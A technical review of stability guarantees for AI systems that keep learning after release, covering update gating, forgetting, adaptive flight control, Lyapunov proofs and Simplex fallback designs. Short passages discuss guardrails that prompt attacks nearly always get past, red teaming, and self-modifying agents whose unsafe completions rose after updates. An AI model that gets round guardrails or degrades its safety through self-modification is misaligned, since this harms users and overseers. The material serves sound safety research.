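# Learning frameworks with stability guarantees for adaptive AI systems: what exists and what is missing

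## What stability means for a system that keeps learning

An adaptive AI system is one in which the parts that determine its behaviour keep changing after deployment. Those parts may be the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts), the settings of a controller, or the prompts, memories and tools of a software agent. With most machine-learning systems, a developer instead trains a model, tests it and releases a fixed copy. In an adaptive system, any of a series of changed versions (*candidates*) may replace the version in use (the *incumbent*). A *stability guarantee* is a proved statement that, under stated assumptions, a named property of the system survives those replacements. The property must be named because researchers use "stability" for at least five different things, and an update can have some of them without the others.

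### Why let a system learn after release

Systems usually need to keep learning because their environment changes. Fraudsters change their tactics, sensors wear out and customers want new things, so a model trained once receives inputs unlike those it learned from. This mismatch is called *distribution shift*. Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues argue in *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) that it affects nearly every real application.

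The case for learning after release is clearest in reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and feedback. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose the next action or word. Its *reward* is a number that scores the result, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) lists four ways in which the task can change after release. The system's own actions can alter its surroundings, as when a recommender shifts its users' tastes. Outside conditions can change with the seasons or with wear. The owners' goals can change, and the system can meet situations that its training didn't include.

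Their examples come from products in daily use. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its makers use users' responses to train a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. One such update made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft let its system for matching drivers to riders learn from live outcomes and earned more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Factories face the same problem at a slower pace. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. Methods built to learn new configurations without losing old ones reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. Because those alternatives included other ways of updating a model, the figure mostly reflects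 the benefit of updating carefully rather than of updating at all.

Some systems do not need to keep learning. A checkers program that has provably solved the game, for example, cannot improve by playing more. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to systems that still receive a trustworthy reward signal and face a world too complex to master beforehand.

### Five properties under one name

Control engineers call a system stable when its state stays within limits and disturbances do not grow. In an adaptive system, this *bounded behaviour* must extend to the learning, because the weights respond to data that the system's own actions help produce. *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems* (2026) points out that ordinary training reduces error on a fixed dataset, which does not by itself ensure stability when data arrive one after another from a changing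 environment. The usual proof in this field uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, cannot rise. Boundedness is a weak guarantee, because a system that has settled on a wrong answer also satisfies it.

*Performance that never falls* is a stricter standard, under which each version put into use must score at least as well as the one before. Some researchers define safety as this alone. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes an algorithm by Chandak and colleagues that forecasts how each candidate policy will perform and adopts one only if it is predicted to outperform a known safe policy. This definition is convenient because there is only one number to optimise, but, as Tomashevskiy objects, it ignores any harm the score doesn't measure.

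*Obedience to a safety constraint* brings that harm back as a separate quantity. The system earns a reward r and incurs a cost c at each step t, and the learner looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where E is the expected value, γ is a factor that discounts later steps, and d is the largest cost the owner will tolerate. The constraint must hold while the system learns as well as afterwards. Because it limits an average, a robot can satisfy it and still hit a wall now and then; researchers call such constraints soft, and reserve "hard" for limits that apply at every step. A rising reward does not protect the constraint. According to *SafeAdapt* (2026), updates aimed at better performance often substantially degrade safety on tasks the system met earlier.

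In the literature on continual learning, "stability" nearly always means retention of old abilities. A network trained on something new may abruptly lose what it could do before, a failure called *catastrophic forgetting*. Networks can also lose *plasticity*, the ability to keep learning new things. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests for plasticity by checking whether a model can still improve on a new target within a fixed training budget after long training. *FIRE* (2026) describes a conflict between stability and plasticity, in which strong stability can make a model rigid and excessive plasticity can make it lose past knowledge.

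The newest of the five is *unchanged behaviour outside an intended area*. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, ask developers to declare, before training, the region E of inputs that an update is meant to affect. They call the update's effect elsewhere *leakage*:

λ(E) = P(the decision changes | the input lies outside E)

Improvements outside E count as leakage too. The measure shows where an update acted and is silent on whether the changes were good.

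Two tools apply to several of these properties. The first is *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the incumbent gives answer y probability p(y) and the candidate gives it q(y), the divergence is Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)). If the incumbent puts 90% on answer A and 10% on B, a candidate that puts 80% on A and 20% on B has a divergence of about 0.04 (using natural logarithms) and still answers A, while a candidate with 40% on A and 60% on B has a divergence of about 0.55 and now answers B. Identical models have a divergence of zero. A developer can use the measure to detect shifts in a model's probabilities before any answer changes, or to limit those shifts.

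The other tool is the *anytime-valid test*, whose error rate holds however often the operator looks at the results and whenever the sampling stops. An operator comparing two versions on live traffic can therefore check the results every day and stop once they are clear. The 5% error rate of an ordinary significance test holds only for one look at a sample of a size fixed beforehand, and each further look gives a bad candidate another chance to pass by luck.

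### One update, five verdicts

Suppose that an operator puts the same 1,000 queries to both versions. The incumbent answers 800 correctly and the candidate 820.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Incumbent wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

On these queries, the update satisfies *performance that never falls* if performance means average accuracy. This is less certain for all traffic, because the net gain of 20 comes from 140 queries on which exactly one version was right, and a 95% confidence interval for the true gain runs from about −0.3 to +4.3 percentage points. If performance means that no individual answer gets worse, the update fails on 60 queries. Sheng and Lu (2026) study these *negative flips* in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* and measure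 them as a share of the old version's correct answers, which here is 60 of 800, or 7.5%.

*Retention* depends on how the 60 new errors are spread across subjects. The candidate keeps 92.5% of the old correct answers, and if the errors are scattered over many subjects, few people would call that forgetting. If all 60 came from the 70 tax questions that the incumbent used to answer correctly, the candidate has lost a skill, but the totals in the table would be the same. *Obedience to a safety constraint* cannot be read from the table, because a wrong answer is not necessarily unsafe and a right answer is not necessarily safe. One new wrong answer about a drug dose could break a hard constraint that 59 errors about film history would leave intact. *Bounded behaviour* is a property of the whole run of updates, so a single comparison gives almost no information about it.

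For *unchanged behaviour outside an intended area*, suppose the developer had declared medical questions as the intended area, and 100 of the 1,000 queries were medical. At least 140 answers changed, so at least 40 of the changes were on the 900 non-medical queries, a leakage of at least 4.4%. If the 140 changes were spread evenly across all queries, the leakage would be 14%. It could be higher still, because the candidate may have exchanged one wrong answer for another on some of the 120 queries that both versions missed.

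In two studies of real updates, average accuracy rose while some answers that had been right became wrong. Usama and Qadir trained a model from the open Qwen family on medical material and tested it on other subjects. Its accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points, but 9.9% of its decisions changed, including 7.7% that switched between right and wrong. Sheng and Lu studied five updates between successive public releases in four model families. Each update raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 points. Of the problems analyzed from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the older versions solved between 43 and 125, and each newer version failed on 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

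The flips are also hard to spot as they happen. Sheng and Lu tested whether a model's confidence, or its divergence from the old version, could identify them, and no signal worked best across tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model, which fixes some flips but also discards correct new answers. Of the three cases they highlight, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

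### Is it safer to freeze the system?

A stability guarantee is worth something only if useful updates can still get through. If an operator rejects every candidate, the system learns nothing but scores perfectly on stability. This is because the incumbent compared with itself has a KL divergence of zero, no negative flips, full retention and no leakage. The declared region has a similar loophole. A developer who declares all possible inputs can never have leakage, so Usama and Qadir report the size of the region alongside the leakage.

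The perfect record also compares the incumbent only with itself, even though its environment may have changed. Tomashevskiy gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers set its limit at 40 miles an hour after tests in one environment. The same limit can be dangerous on a fast highway, in rain or off the road, so the car can become less safe even though the rule hasn't changed.

Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed policy in a changing world either degrades or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. They are responding to the objection that a fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it exhaustively and catalogue its failures. Their argument is a fair answer to the claim that freezing a policy has no downside, but it doesn't show that a system that keeps learning does less harm. Showing that would require comparing the harm done by both kinds of system in the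 same setting.

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters meant to stop an AI system from producing forbidden content, can withstand every hostile prompt. The announcement, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, concludes that developers must give up "one and done" security and keep updating.

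*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the full proof, which adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.
2. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only when it receives a valid proof. Choose a number n and take the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
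3. Now write a program that runs through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. Apart from n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down, the length of this program is fixed. For large n it is therefore shorter than n.
4. If the program ever printed a prompt, a program shorter than n would have output that prompt, and the checker would have accepted a falsehood. So the program never prints anything, and the checker can prove none of these true statements.

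The theorem limits what the checker can prove about how far a prompt can be compressed. A guardrail has to detect whether a prompt is forbidden, and nothing in the four steps connects the two. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing the letter z forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, yet a one-line filter catches them all. The search program in step 3 even relies on a procedure that can list the forbidden prompts. Vassilev's conclusion that some hostile prompts "will evade any policy" therefore does not follow from the theorem.

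A second version of the theorem, for systems with a maximum prompt length, has the same gap. In one of its two cases, the theorem holds only because the statement is false, and a sound checker never accepts a false statement.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer updating a guardrail to freezing it, because it applies to every checker, including one that is improved each week. Other evidence supports the practical advice better. Human language is ambiguous, real policies are far vaguer than a ban on one letter, and Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. Attackers keep searching, and once a prompt gets past a frozen guardrail, it will always work. NIST recommends that red teams (people hired to attack the system) look for such prompts first, that developers update the guardrails against whatever the red teams find, and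 that operators prepare to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is for new attacks to require more resources than attackers have.

There are good empirical reasons to think a frozen system is unsafe where conditions change or opponents adapt. But every repaired guardrail is also a candidate update, which may block harmless requests or reintroduce an old vulnerability. The advice to update continuously therefore makes it more urgent to find a way to keep updates stable, but does not provide one.

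### How surveys sort the methods, and what they leave out

Surveys of continual learning mostly sort methods by how they reduce forgetting. Bidaki, Mohammadkhah and colleagues (2025), in *Online Continual Learning*, reviewed 81 approaches and found three families: replay, which mixes stored old examples into new training; architecture, which gives new tasks their own parts of the network; and regularisation, which penalises changes likely to damage old knowledge. For language models, *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) adds a family that controls the direction of each weight update. These categories describe how a method works but leave out what anyone has proved about it. None of Bidaki and colleagues' five research questions concerns guarantees. Cabrera Martin and colleagues, who cover more than 100 studies of drift and forgetting, excluded work without empirical validation,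 which is sensible but also removes purely theoretical results.

Work on safe learning has the opposite gap. Tomashevskiy found that earlier surveys of safe reinforcement learning assume an environment that never changes, while surveys of learning in changing environments leave out safety constraints. His own review covers both subjects and sorts methods by how they respond to change: some stay within familiar conditions, some adjust afterward, some try to identify the new situation quickly, and some try to predict it. But he excludes catastrophic forgetting and settings where several systems learn at once, because he considers both to need separate research. None of these surveys identifies which methods both keep a system within its constraints and preserve its old abilities in a changing environment.

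Tomashevskiy reports that most of the methods require some quantity, such as performance, to change smoothly, which in practice restricts them to environments that change slowly. Several require advance knowledge of which states are safe. All but two give only soft guarantees, and those two also depend on prior knowledge: one requires a specification of what the system must reach and avoid, and the other requires the set of unsafe states for every task. These requirements are hard to meet for a system that will face unforeseen tasks.

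The newest surveys cover self-evolving agents, which are language-model systems that rewrite their own memories, tools or workflows as they work. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on 683 papers and classifies each change by the part of the agent altered and the operation that altered it. It reports much work on keeping harmful material out, but little on repairing everything a bad update has influenced or on retesting the agent once it resumes learning. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) notes that most methods for improving agents put task scores ahead of safety constraints. Its claim that laws such as the EU AI Act assume static models is too strong because, as Usama and Qadir point out, the Act does not require a new assessment of a learning system if the first one already covered the changes.

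*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that safety declined under every form of self-modification it examined. In one agent that operates a computer through its screen, the rate of unsafe completions on a safety benchmark rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on systems that learn to simulate their surroundings, makes the more general point that successful adaptation is not evidence that an update preserved safety. It is still unknown whether a self-modifying system can preserve a safety property from cycle to cycle without human input.

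### Four questions for every case

The existing categories do not separate what people have proved from what they have observed, so we ask the same four questions about each case below.

A stability guarantee covers only the property it was proved for. For example, a system whose behaviour is proved to stay bounded may still forget what it has learned, and limiting KL divergence does not by itself limit harm.

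A stability guarantee depends on assumptions. It may require slow change, a list of safe states, or test queries that resemble future traffic. If an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer applies, even though the proof is still correct.

A stability guarantee should state how many updates it covers, because risk accumulates. Suppose a *gate*, the test that a candidate must pass before it replaces the incumbent, lets a harmful candidate through 5% of the time. If it tests twenty harmful candidates independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To limit this risk, a developer can fix an *error budget*, a total probability of wrong approvals for the whole sequence, and divide it among the tests. Small permitted changes also add up. Four updates that each alter 5% of decisions can together alter 20%.

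*How much does the guarantee limit learning?* A guarantee may slow or shrink updates, require more data, or exclude good candidates. In the example above, a gate that rejected any candidate with a negative flip would have preserved 60 correct answers but prevented 80 corrections.

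## Adaptive flight control and update rules proved stable

Adaptive control began with aircraft. The same movement of a tail surface turns an aircraft sharply in dense air but hardly at all in thin air, so a controller with fixed settings will be too strong at one altitude or too weak at another. The most important setting is the *gain*, or how far the controller moves a surface for each unit of error in the aircraft's rotation. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), US Air Force studies in 1956 found that a controller could in theory adjust its own gain in flight. After trials on two jet fighters, such a controller first flew on the X-15 rocket plane in December 1961. In a flight of about 12 minutes, the X-15 could climb from dense air to above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air.

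### The loss of the X-15-3

The controller, Honeywell's MH-96, raised its gain until the control loop was about to oscillate and held it there. A filter picked out oscillations near the loop's natural frequency. The controller lowered the gain when these were stronger than a preset level and raised it otherwise. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, report that pilots found the MH-96 clearly better than a fixed-gain system in thin air and early re-entry, and about the same elsewhere.

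They also describe two ways the rule could go wrong. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements can all contain the frequency that the filter detects, which makes the gain fall too low. A large, slow signal can saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, which makes the gain rise too high. The loop then becomes unstable, and the control surfaces swing back and forth as fast as they can move, in a self-sustaining oscillation called a limit cycle.

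On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3, the only X-15 with an MH-96, on its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the flight. A minute after launch, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Malfunction lights came on, Adams lost his pitch and roll dampers, and the aircraft drifted off its heading while ground control told him he was in good shape. He then switched to manual control of the small steering rockets and seems to have misread a two-mode display. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. He recovered from it half a minute later in an inverted dive, and at 10:34:37 the MH-96 went into a limit cycle. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

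The limit cycle began 36 seconds after Adams reported the spin, so it cannot have caused the spin. But Barshi and colleagues conclude that it produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented it by switching the MH-96 off when he took manual control. The controller may also have contributed earlier, because the electrical noise had repeatedly driven its gains too low, according to Thompson and Welsh. Managers also contributed by not requiring environmental tests of the experiment, and the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the accident board's recommendations included a heading display for the control room and vertigo screening for pilots.

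In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the X-15 that was lost in 1967. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 controller and, 80 seconds into the flight, cut one control surface's effectiveness by 80%. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading and later spun, much as the real one had. With a modern adaptive controller that had a stability proof, it recovered and completed the flight.

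Dydek and colleagues conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such controllers, which is too strong. They designed their controller for weakened and saturated control surfaces, and they simulated a weakened control surface as the fault. The real fault also affected the pilot's instruments, and the simulation used a simple automatic controller in place of the pilot. They worked from the radio transcript because they believed no recorded flight data were available, although Thompson and Welsh had already published a plot of the gain during that flight.

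The MH-96 had no stability guarantee, so the accident did not refute one. It showed that 64 flights without a disaster provide little evidence about how a controller will behave in conditions those flights never met. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, describe how the field, which had first sought better performance, turned to controllers whose stability could be proved.

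### The simplest controller with a proof

In most of these proofs, a Lyapunov function assigns a number V to every state. V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and never rises while the system runs. If V also grows without limit as the state moves away from the target, the state must stay within a bounded region around the target. A designer can check whether V rises without solving the equations of motion.

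For an adaptive controller, the state has to include the gain, since the gain changes too. Let x be an unwanted rotation that the controller should bring to zero, and let x' be its rate of change. The system under control, which engineers call the plant, follows

x' = ax + u

where u is the control action and a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, the rotation grows when left alone. The controller applies u = −kx, where k is the gain, so x' = (a − k)x, and x dies out if k is greater than a. Because nobody knows a, the controller raises k for as long as any error remains:

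k' = g·x²

Here g is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation. For the proof, pick any number k* above a and define

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g)

1. By the chain rule, V' = x·x' + (k − k*)·k'/g.
2. Substituting the two equations gives V' = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x².
3. The terms with k cancel, which leaves V' = (a − k*)x². Since k* is greater than a, this is never positive.

So V cannot rise, and both x and k stay bounded. V also falls whenever x is not zero, and it is bounded below, so x must tend to zero. The designer never needs to know a or k*, because k* appears only in the proof. The guarantee covers every change of the gain for as long as the system runs, so the designer doesn't need to test each new gain before use, unlike in Kim and Ng's method of screening controllers.

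The proof shows that x stays bounded, but x could still grow enough to destroy an aircraft. For example, if a = 1, g = 1, and the initial values are k = 0 and x = 0.01, x climbs to about 1, a hundred times its initial value, before k exceeds a and x begins to shrink.

### How the guarantee breaks

The proof assumes that the equation for x is complete. Suppose a steady wind adds a constant push d, so that x' = ax + u + d. Then x settles near d/(k − a) instead of zero. Because x² stays positive, k keeps rising, slowly but without limit, and k − a grows roughly as the cube root of 3gd²t, where t is time.

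A high gain would be harmless if the aircraft responded instantly, but actuators and sensors take time to react. In this example, one short lag does no damage, but two can make the loop unstable. With a = 1 and two lags of 0.1 seconds each, the loop is stable only while k is between 1 and 16.2. If g and d are both 1, k passes 16.2 after about 20 minutes. Until then the error shrinks steadily, to about 0.07, so an operator who watched only the error would see the controller improving until the loop became unstable. Once the loop starts to oscillate, x² grows and makes k rise faster.

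Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that existing adaptive algorithms had this kind of weakness. They found two operators with infinite gain in the equations that govern the errors, so a limited input can produce an unlimited output. Their counterexamples use ordinary signals, such as a command that oscillates at a particular frequency or a small disturbance in the measured output. Either can drive the controller's gain up until fast dynamics missing from the designer's model make the loop unstable. An oscillating command can do this because, at some frequency, the missing dynamics delay the response by half a cycle. The corrections then arrive with the wrong sign, so the error persists and the update rule keeps raising the gain.

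Rohrs's thesis, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, covered three widely used families of adaptive controller, in both continuous and discrete time. When Rohrs and colleagues published their paper in a journal in 1985, the editor noted that it had already spurred years of discussion and added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. The counterexamples are consistent with the earlier stability theorems because they violate the theorems' assumption that the designer's model includes all of the plant's dynamics. No physical system satisfies this assumption exactly.

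### Repairs and what they cost

Engineers use three standard repairs. A *dead zone* stops the updates while the error is small, *leakage* constantly pulls the gain back towards zero, and *projection* keeps the gain within fixed limits. The table shows each repair applied to the example above, with a = g = d = 1.

| Update rule | Gain under the steady push | What the repair gives up |
|---|---|---|
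| Original rule | Rises without limit, passing 16.2 after about 20 minutes | |
| Dead zone: no update while x is within ±0.1 | Stops at 11 | Errors of up to 0.1 can remain, and the designer must know roughly how large disturbances will be |
| Leakage: k' = g·x² − 0.01k | Settles near 5.3 | Even with no push, x settles at 0.1 in size instead of zero |
| Projection: k may not exceed 10 | Stops at 10 | The designer must know in advance that a is below 10 |

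Each repair works here only because its setting suits the plant. With a dead zone half as wide, the gain would climb to 21 and the loop would become unstable. With leakage, the gain decays in quiet conditions until it can no longer keep x small, so the controller gradually loses what it has learned.

More recent proofs also need some advance knowledge. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics without restricting the plant's starting state. The result covers linear plants that do not change over time and whose full state can be measured. Nguyen, at NASA's Ames Research Center, revisited the Rohrs counterexample with another modified update rule and found that the rule's main parameter has a limiting value that depends on the nature of the uncertainty.

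Adaptive controllers are also hard to certify. *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, by Orr and VanZwieten, reports that engineers often cannot carry out the stability analysis for a model as complex as a real rocket, or cannot reconcile it with the classical requirements. NASA has nevertheless returned to adaptive control in a more limited role. The control system for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15 (NASA, 2015). A conventional controller flies the rocket, and an adaptive component scales the controller's gain to help in extreme conditions. *In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode*, by VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues, describes a test of this component on a jet fighter.

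### A Lyapunov function for a classifier

Machine learning has few guarantees of this kind. Jena, Li and Xie observe in *LILAD* that existing methods for learning a model of a physical system generally address either stability or adaptability, but not both. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to combine the two in LS-OGD, a method for a classifier that keeps learning while its data change. They presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in *Lyapunov-Stable Adaptive Control for Multimodal Concept Drift*.

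The classifier judges from text and images whether a news item is real or fake. One network scores the text, another scores the image, and the system combines the scores as

z = α·z(text) + (1 − α)·z(image)

The networks keep training on new labelled items while a controller adjusts the *fusion weight* α and the *learning rate* η, which sets how far each training step moves the networks' weights. In the theory, η rises when errors rise, and α moves towards whichever source has been more accurate. In one worked example, the text network's error is 0.8 and the image network's is 0.2, so α falls by 0.03 per step. Starting from 0.5, α would reach zero in 17 steps, and the text would then have no influence.

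The main theorem takes V = e²/2 as its Lyapunov function, where e is the prediction error. It makes three assumptions:

- The drift in any one step never exceeds a fixed size, δmax.
- The model is flexible enough to reach the minimum error on every stable stretch of data.
- Small changes in the error or the settings have proportionally small effects.

If the controller also makes only small adjustments and the initial error is not too large, the error eventually enters a band around zero and stays there. If the drift stops, the error tends to zero. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified system:

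e(next) = (1 − ηλ)·e + δ

Here δ is the drift in that step and λ measures how well learning reduces the error. If ηλ is between 0 and 1, the error ends up no larger than about δmax/(ηλ). With δmax = 0.01 and ηλ = 0.1, this limit is 0.1. Slower learning weakens the guarantee, since halving the learning rate η doubles the limit.

The general proof has a gap at this point. When Pan and colleagues first work out how V changes, the drift contributes a term e·δ. In their final inequality the term is η·e·δ, and they do not explain the extra factor. Because η is far below 1, this factor makes drift look much less harmful than it is. Under the proof, the designer must then make η small enough, but in the simplified system a smaller η widens the band. The proof also requires every learning step to push the error towards zero, which does not follow from the assumption that good weights exist, since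 training may not find them. A version of the theorem could probably be proved if this requirement were made an explicit assumption and η had a firm lower limit.

Pan and colleagues do not calculate the width of the band for their classifier, and without it even a repaired theorem would guarantee little. In the experiments they define e as 1 minus accuracy, which cannot exceed 1 under any controller. They claim in their conference slides to have proved that "the adaptation is safe and effective", but the theorem concerns only the size of the prediction error.

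For the experiments they used M3A, a collection of real and fake news items. They trained the classifier for 1,000 steps on items from 2014 or earlier, then ran LS-OGD for 3,000 steps on later items that they had degraded. They compressed, blurred and added noise to the images, and they replaced keywords in the texts and appended a fixed phrase. A frozen copy of the classifier had an F1 score close to zero on the later items. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of fakes a classifier catches with the share of the items it flags that are fake. LS-OGD scored much higher, although its score fluctuated. They plotted the results as curves and gave no average score for either system.

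This comparison shows that learning from the new data beats not learning from it, but not that the controller helped, because the experiment did not test the same classifier trained on the new data with a constant learning rate and fusion weight.

The controller in the experiments also differed from the one in the theory. It raised the learning rate only when accuracy fell by more than 70% of its earlier value, for example from 90% to below 27%, which is worse than guessing on a balanced two-way choice. When accuracy fell by between 20% and 70%, it lowered the learning rate, although the theory calls for raising it. It also did not have to work out which source had become unreliable, because it used the type of simulated drift to decide which way to shift α.

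LS-OGD also needs correct labels while it is in use, because its controller reacts to measured errors. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that many real applications have few labels, and they suggest extending the analysis to weaker signals such as clicks and upvotes.

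## Switching back to a trusted controller

A stability proof for one update rule does not apply to another, and such proofs are rare for large neural networks. The *Simplex architecture* needs no proof about the learner. An unproved controller runs the system, and engineers prove only that a much simpler controller can take over in time. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) recounts that engineers first used the design to upgrade control systems while the systems were running. Lui Sha set out the principle in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

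### How Simplex works

A Simplex system has two controllers and a monitor. The *advanced controller* is in charge as long as things go well. It may be a neural network that is still learning, and nobody has to verify it. The *baseline controller* is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the system within its safety limits, provided that it takes over early enough. The states from which it can still do so make up the *recoverable set*. While the advanced controller is in charge, the monitor repeats the same steps:

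1. It reads the system's current state.
2. It works out every state that the system could reach before the next reading, whatever the advanced controller does.
3. If all of those states are recoverable, the advanced controller stays in charge.
4. If any of them is not, the baseline controller takes over at once.

In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Islam, Murthy and colleagues find the recoverable set with a function that works much like a Lyapunov function.

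The guarantee follows by induction. If the system is in a recoverable state now, it will be in one at the next reading too, either because the monitor has checked every state the advanced controller could reach by then or because the baseline controller is running. This argument doesn't depend on how the advanced controller chooses its actions, so the controller's weights can change any number of times without affecting the guarantee.

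### A braking example

Suppose a learning system drives a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The baseline controller only brakes, at 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop, so at this speed the recoverable set consists of all positions at least 40 m from the obstacle. The monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds. If the learner cannot accelerate between readings, the car covers 2 m in that time, so the monitor must switch at 42 m. If the learner could accelerate at 3 m/s², the monitor would have to switch at 43.2 m.

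The proof assumed a dry road. On a wet road that halves the car's deceleration, the car needs 80 m to stop, so the old threshold no longer prevents a collision. If the baseline controller starts to brake with 40 m left, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

A threshold of 82 m would be safe on both roads, but on a dry road the car would brake 40 m too early every time. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) instead adds a monitor for uncertainty and a more robust fallback, and shows that the combination handles a class of physical failures as well as software ones. Such a monitor would have to detect the loss of grip before the car was within 82 m of the obstacle.

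Maderbacher and colleagues point out that many papers on Simplex assume a verified baseline controller without verifying one, which forfeits the guarantee. Verification tools also overestimate what the system might do, so the recoverable set comes out too small and the baseline controller takes over needlessly. To address this, they enlarge the set during operation. When the advanced controller proposes a move out of the known set, the baseline controller takes over, and a program checks whether the baseline controller could also have kept the system safe starting from the state the move would have led to. If the program finds a proof, it adds that state to the set, and the monitor will allow the move next time. If not, it searches for a sequence of commands that leads from that state back into the known set. They tested the method on simulated racing cars.

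### Rejecting controllers that would destabilise the system

The Simplex monitor checks the state of the system, while the algorithm in *Stable adaptive control with online learning* (Kim and Ng, 2004) checks each new controller. When the learner proposes new control settings, the algorithm either accepts them or keeps the current ones.

Switching between controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own, so testing them separately can miss the problem. In one example, the state consists of two numbers. Controller 1 multiplies both by 0.9 at each step and adds ten times the old first number to the second. Controller 2 also multiplies both by 0.9, but adds ten times the old second number to the first. Under controller 1 alone, a disturbance of (1, 0) makes the second number climb to about 39 before both numbers decay to zero. If the system alternates between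 the controllers, starting with controller 1, (1, 0) becomes (0.9, 10) and then (100.81, 9), and keeps growing about a hundredfold every two steps.

The method applies to linear systems, which follow

x(next) = Ax + Bu + w, with u = Kx

where x is the state, u the control action, w a disturbance of limited size and K the settings that the learner proposes. Each step therefore multiplies the state by the matrix D = A + BK. The algorithm looks at windows of N steps. It accepts a new K only if, for every m from 1 to N, the last N − m steps followed by m steps with the new K would shrink any state to at most 1 − ε times its size, where ε is a small safety margin.

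The incumbent passed this test for every m, so the system can keep using it for as long as necessary, which makes rejecting a candidate always safe. The remaining effect of an old disturbance then shrinks by the same factor over every window of N steps, and the combined effect of all past disturbances stays bounded. Because the algorithm tests the matrix, not the method that produced it, the theorem allows any online learning method, even a faulty one, as long as its proposals stay below some fixed size.

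The theorem also requires a stable starting controller and exact knowledge of A and B. If the designer knows only a list of possible matrices, the algorithm can test every combination, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with N. The bound is also very loose. Kim and Ng used N = 150 and ε = 0.1 in the experiment with the two controllers, and for these values the formula in their proof gives a bound on the state of more than 10¹⁵⁰ times the size of the disturbance. In the run they plotted, the first component of the state stayed below about 4.

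The learner proposed a switch at every step, but to maintain the guarantee, the algorithm allowed only about one every 140 steps. If N is large enough, the algorithm will accept every proposal from a learner that chooses from a finite set of individually stable controllers and switches slowly enough.

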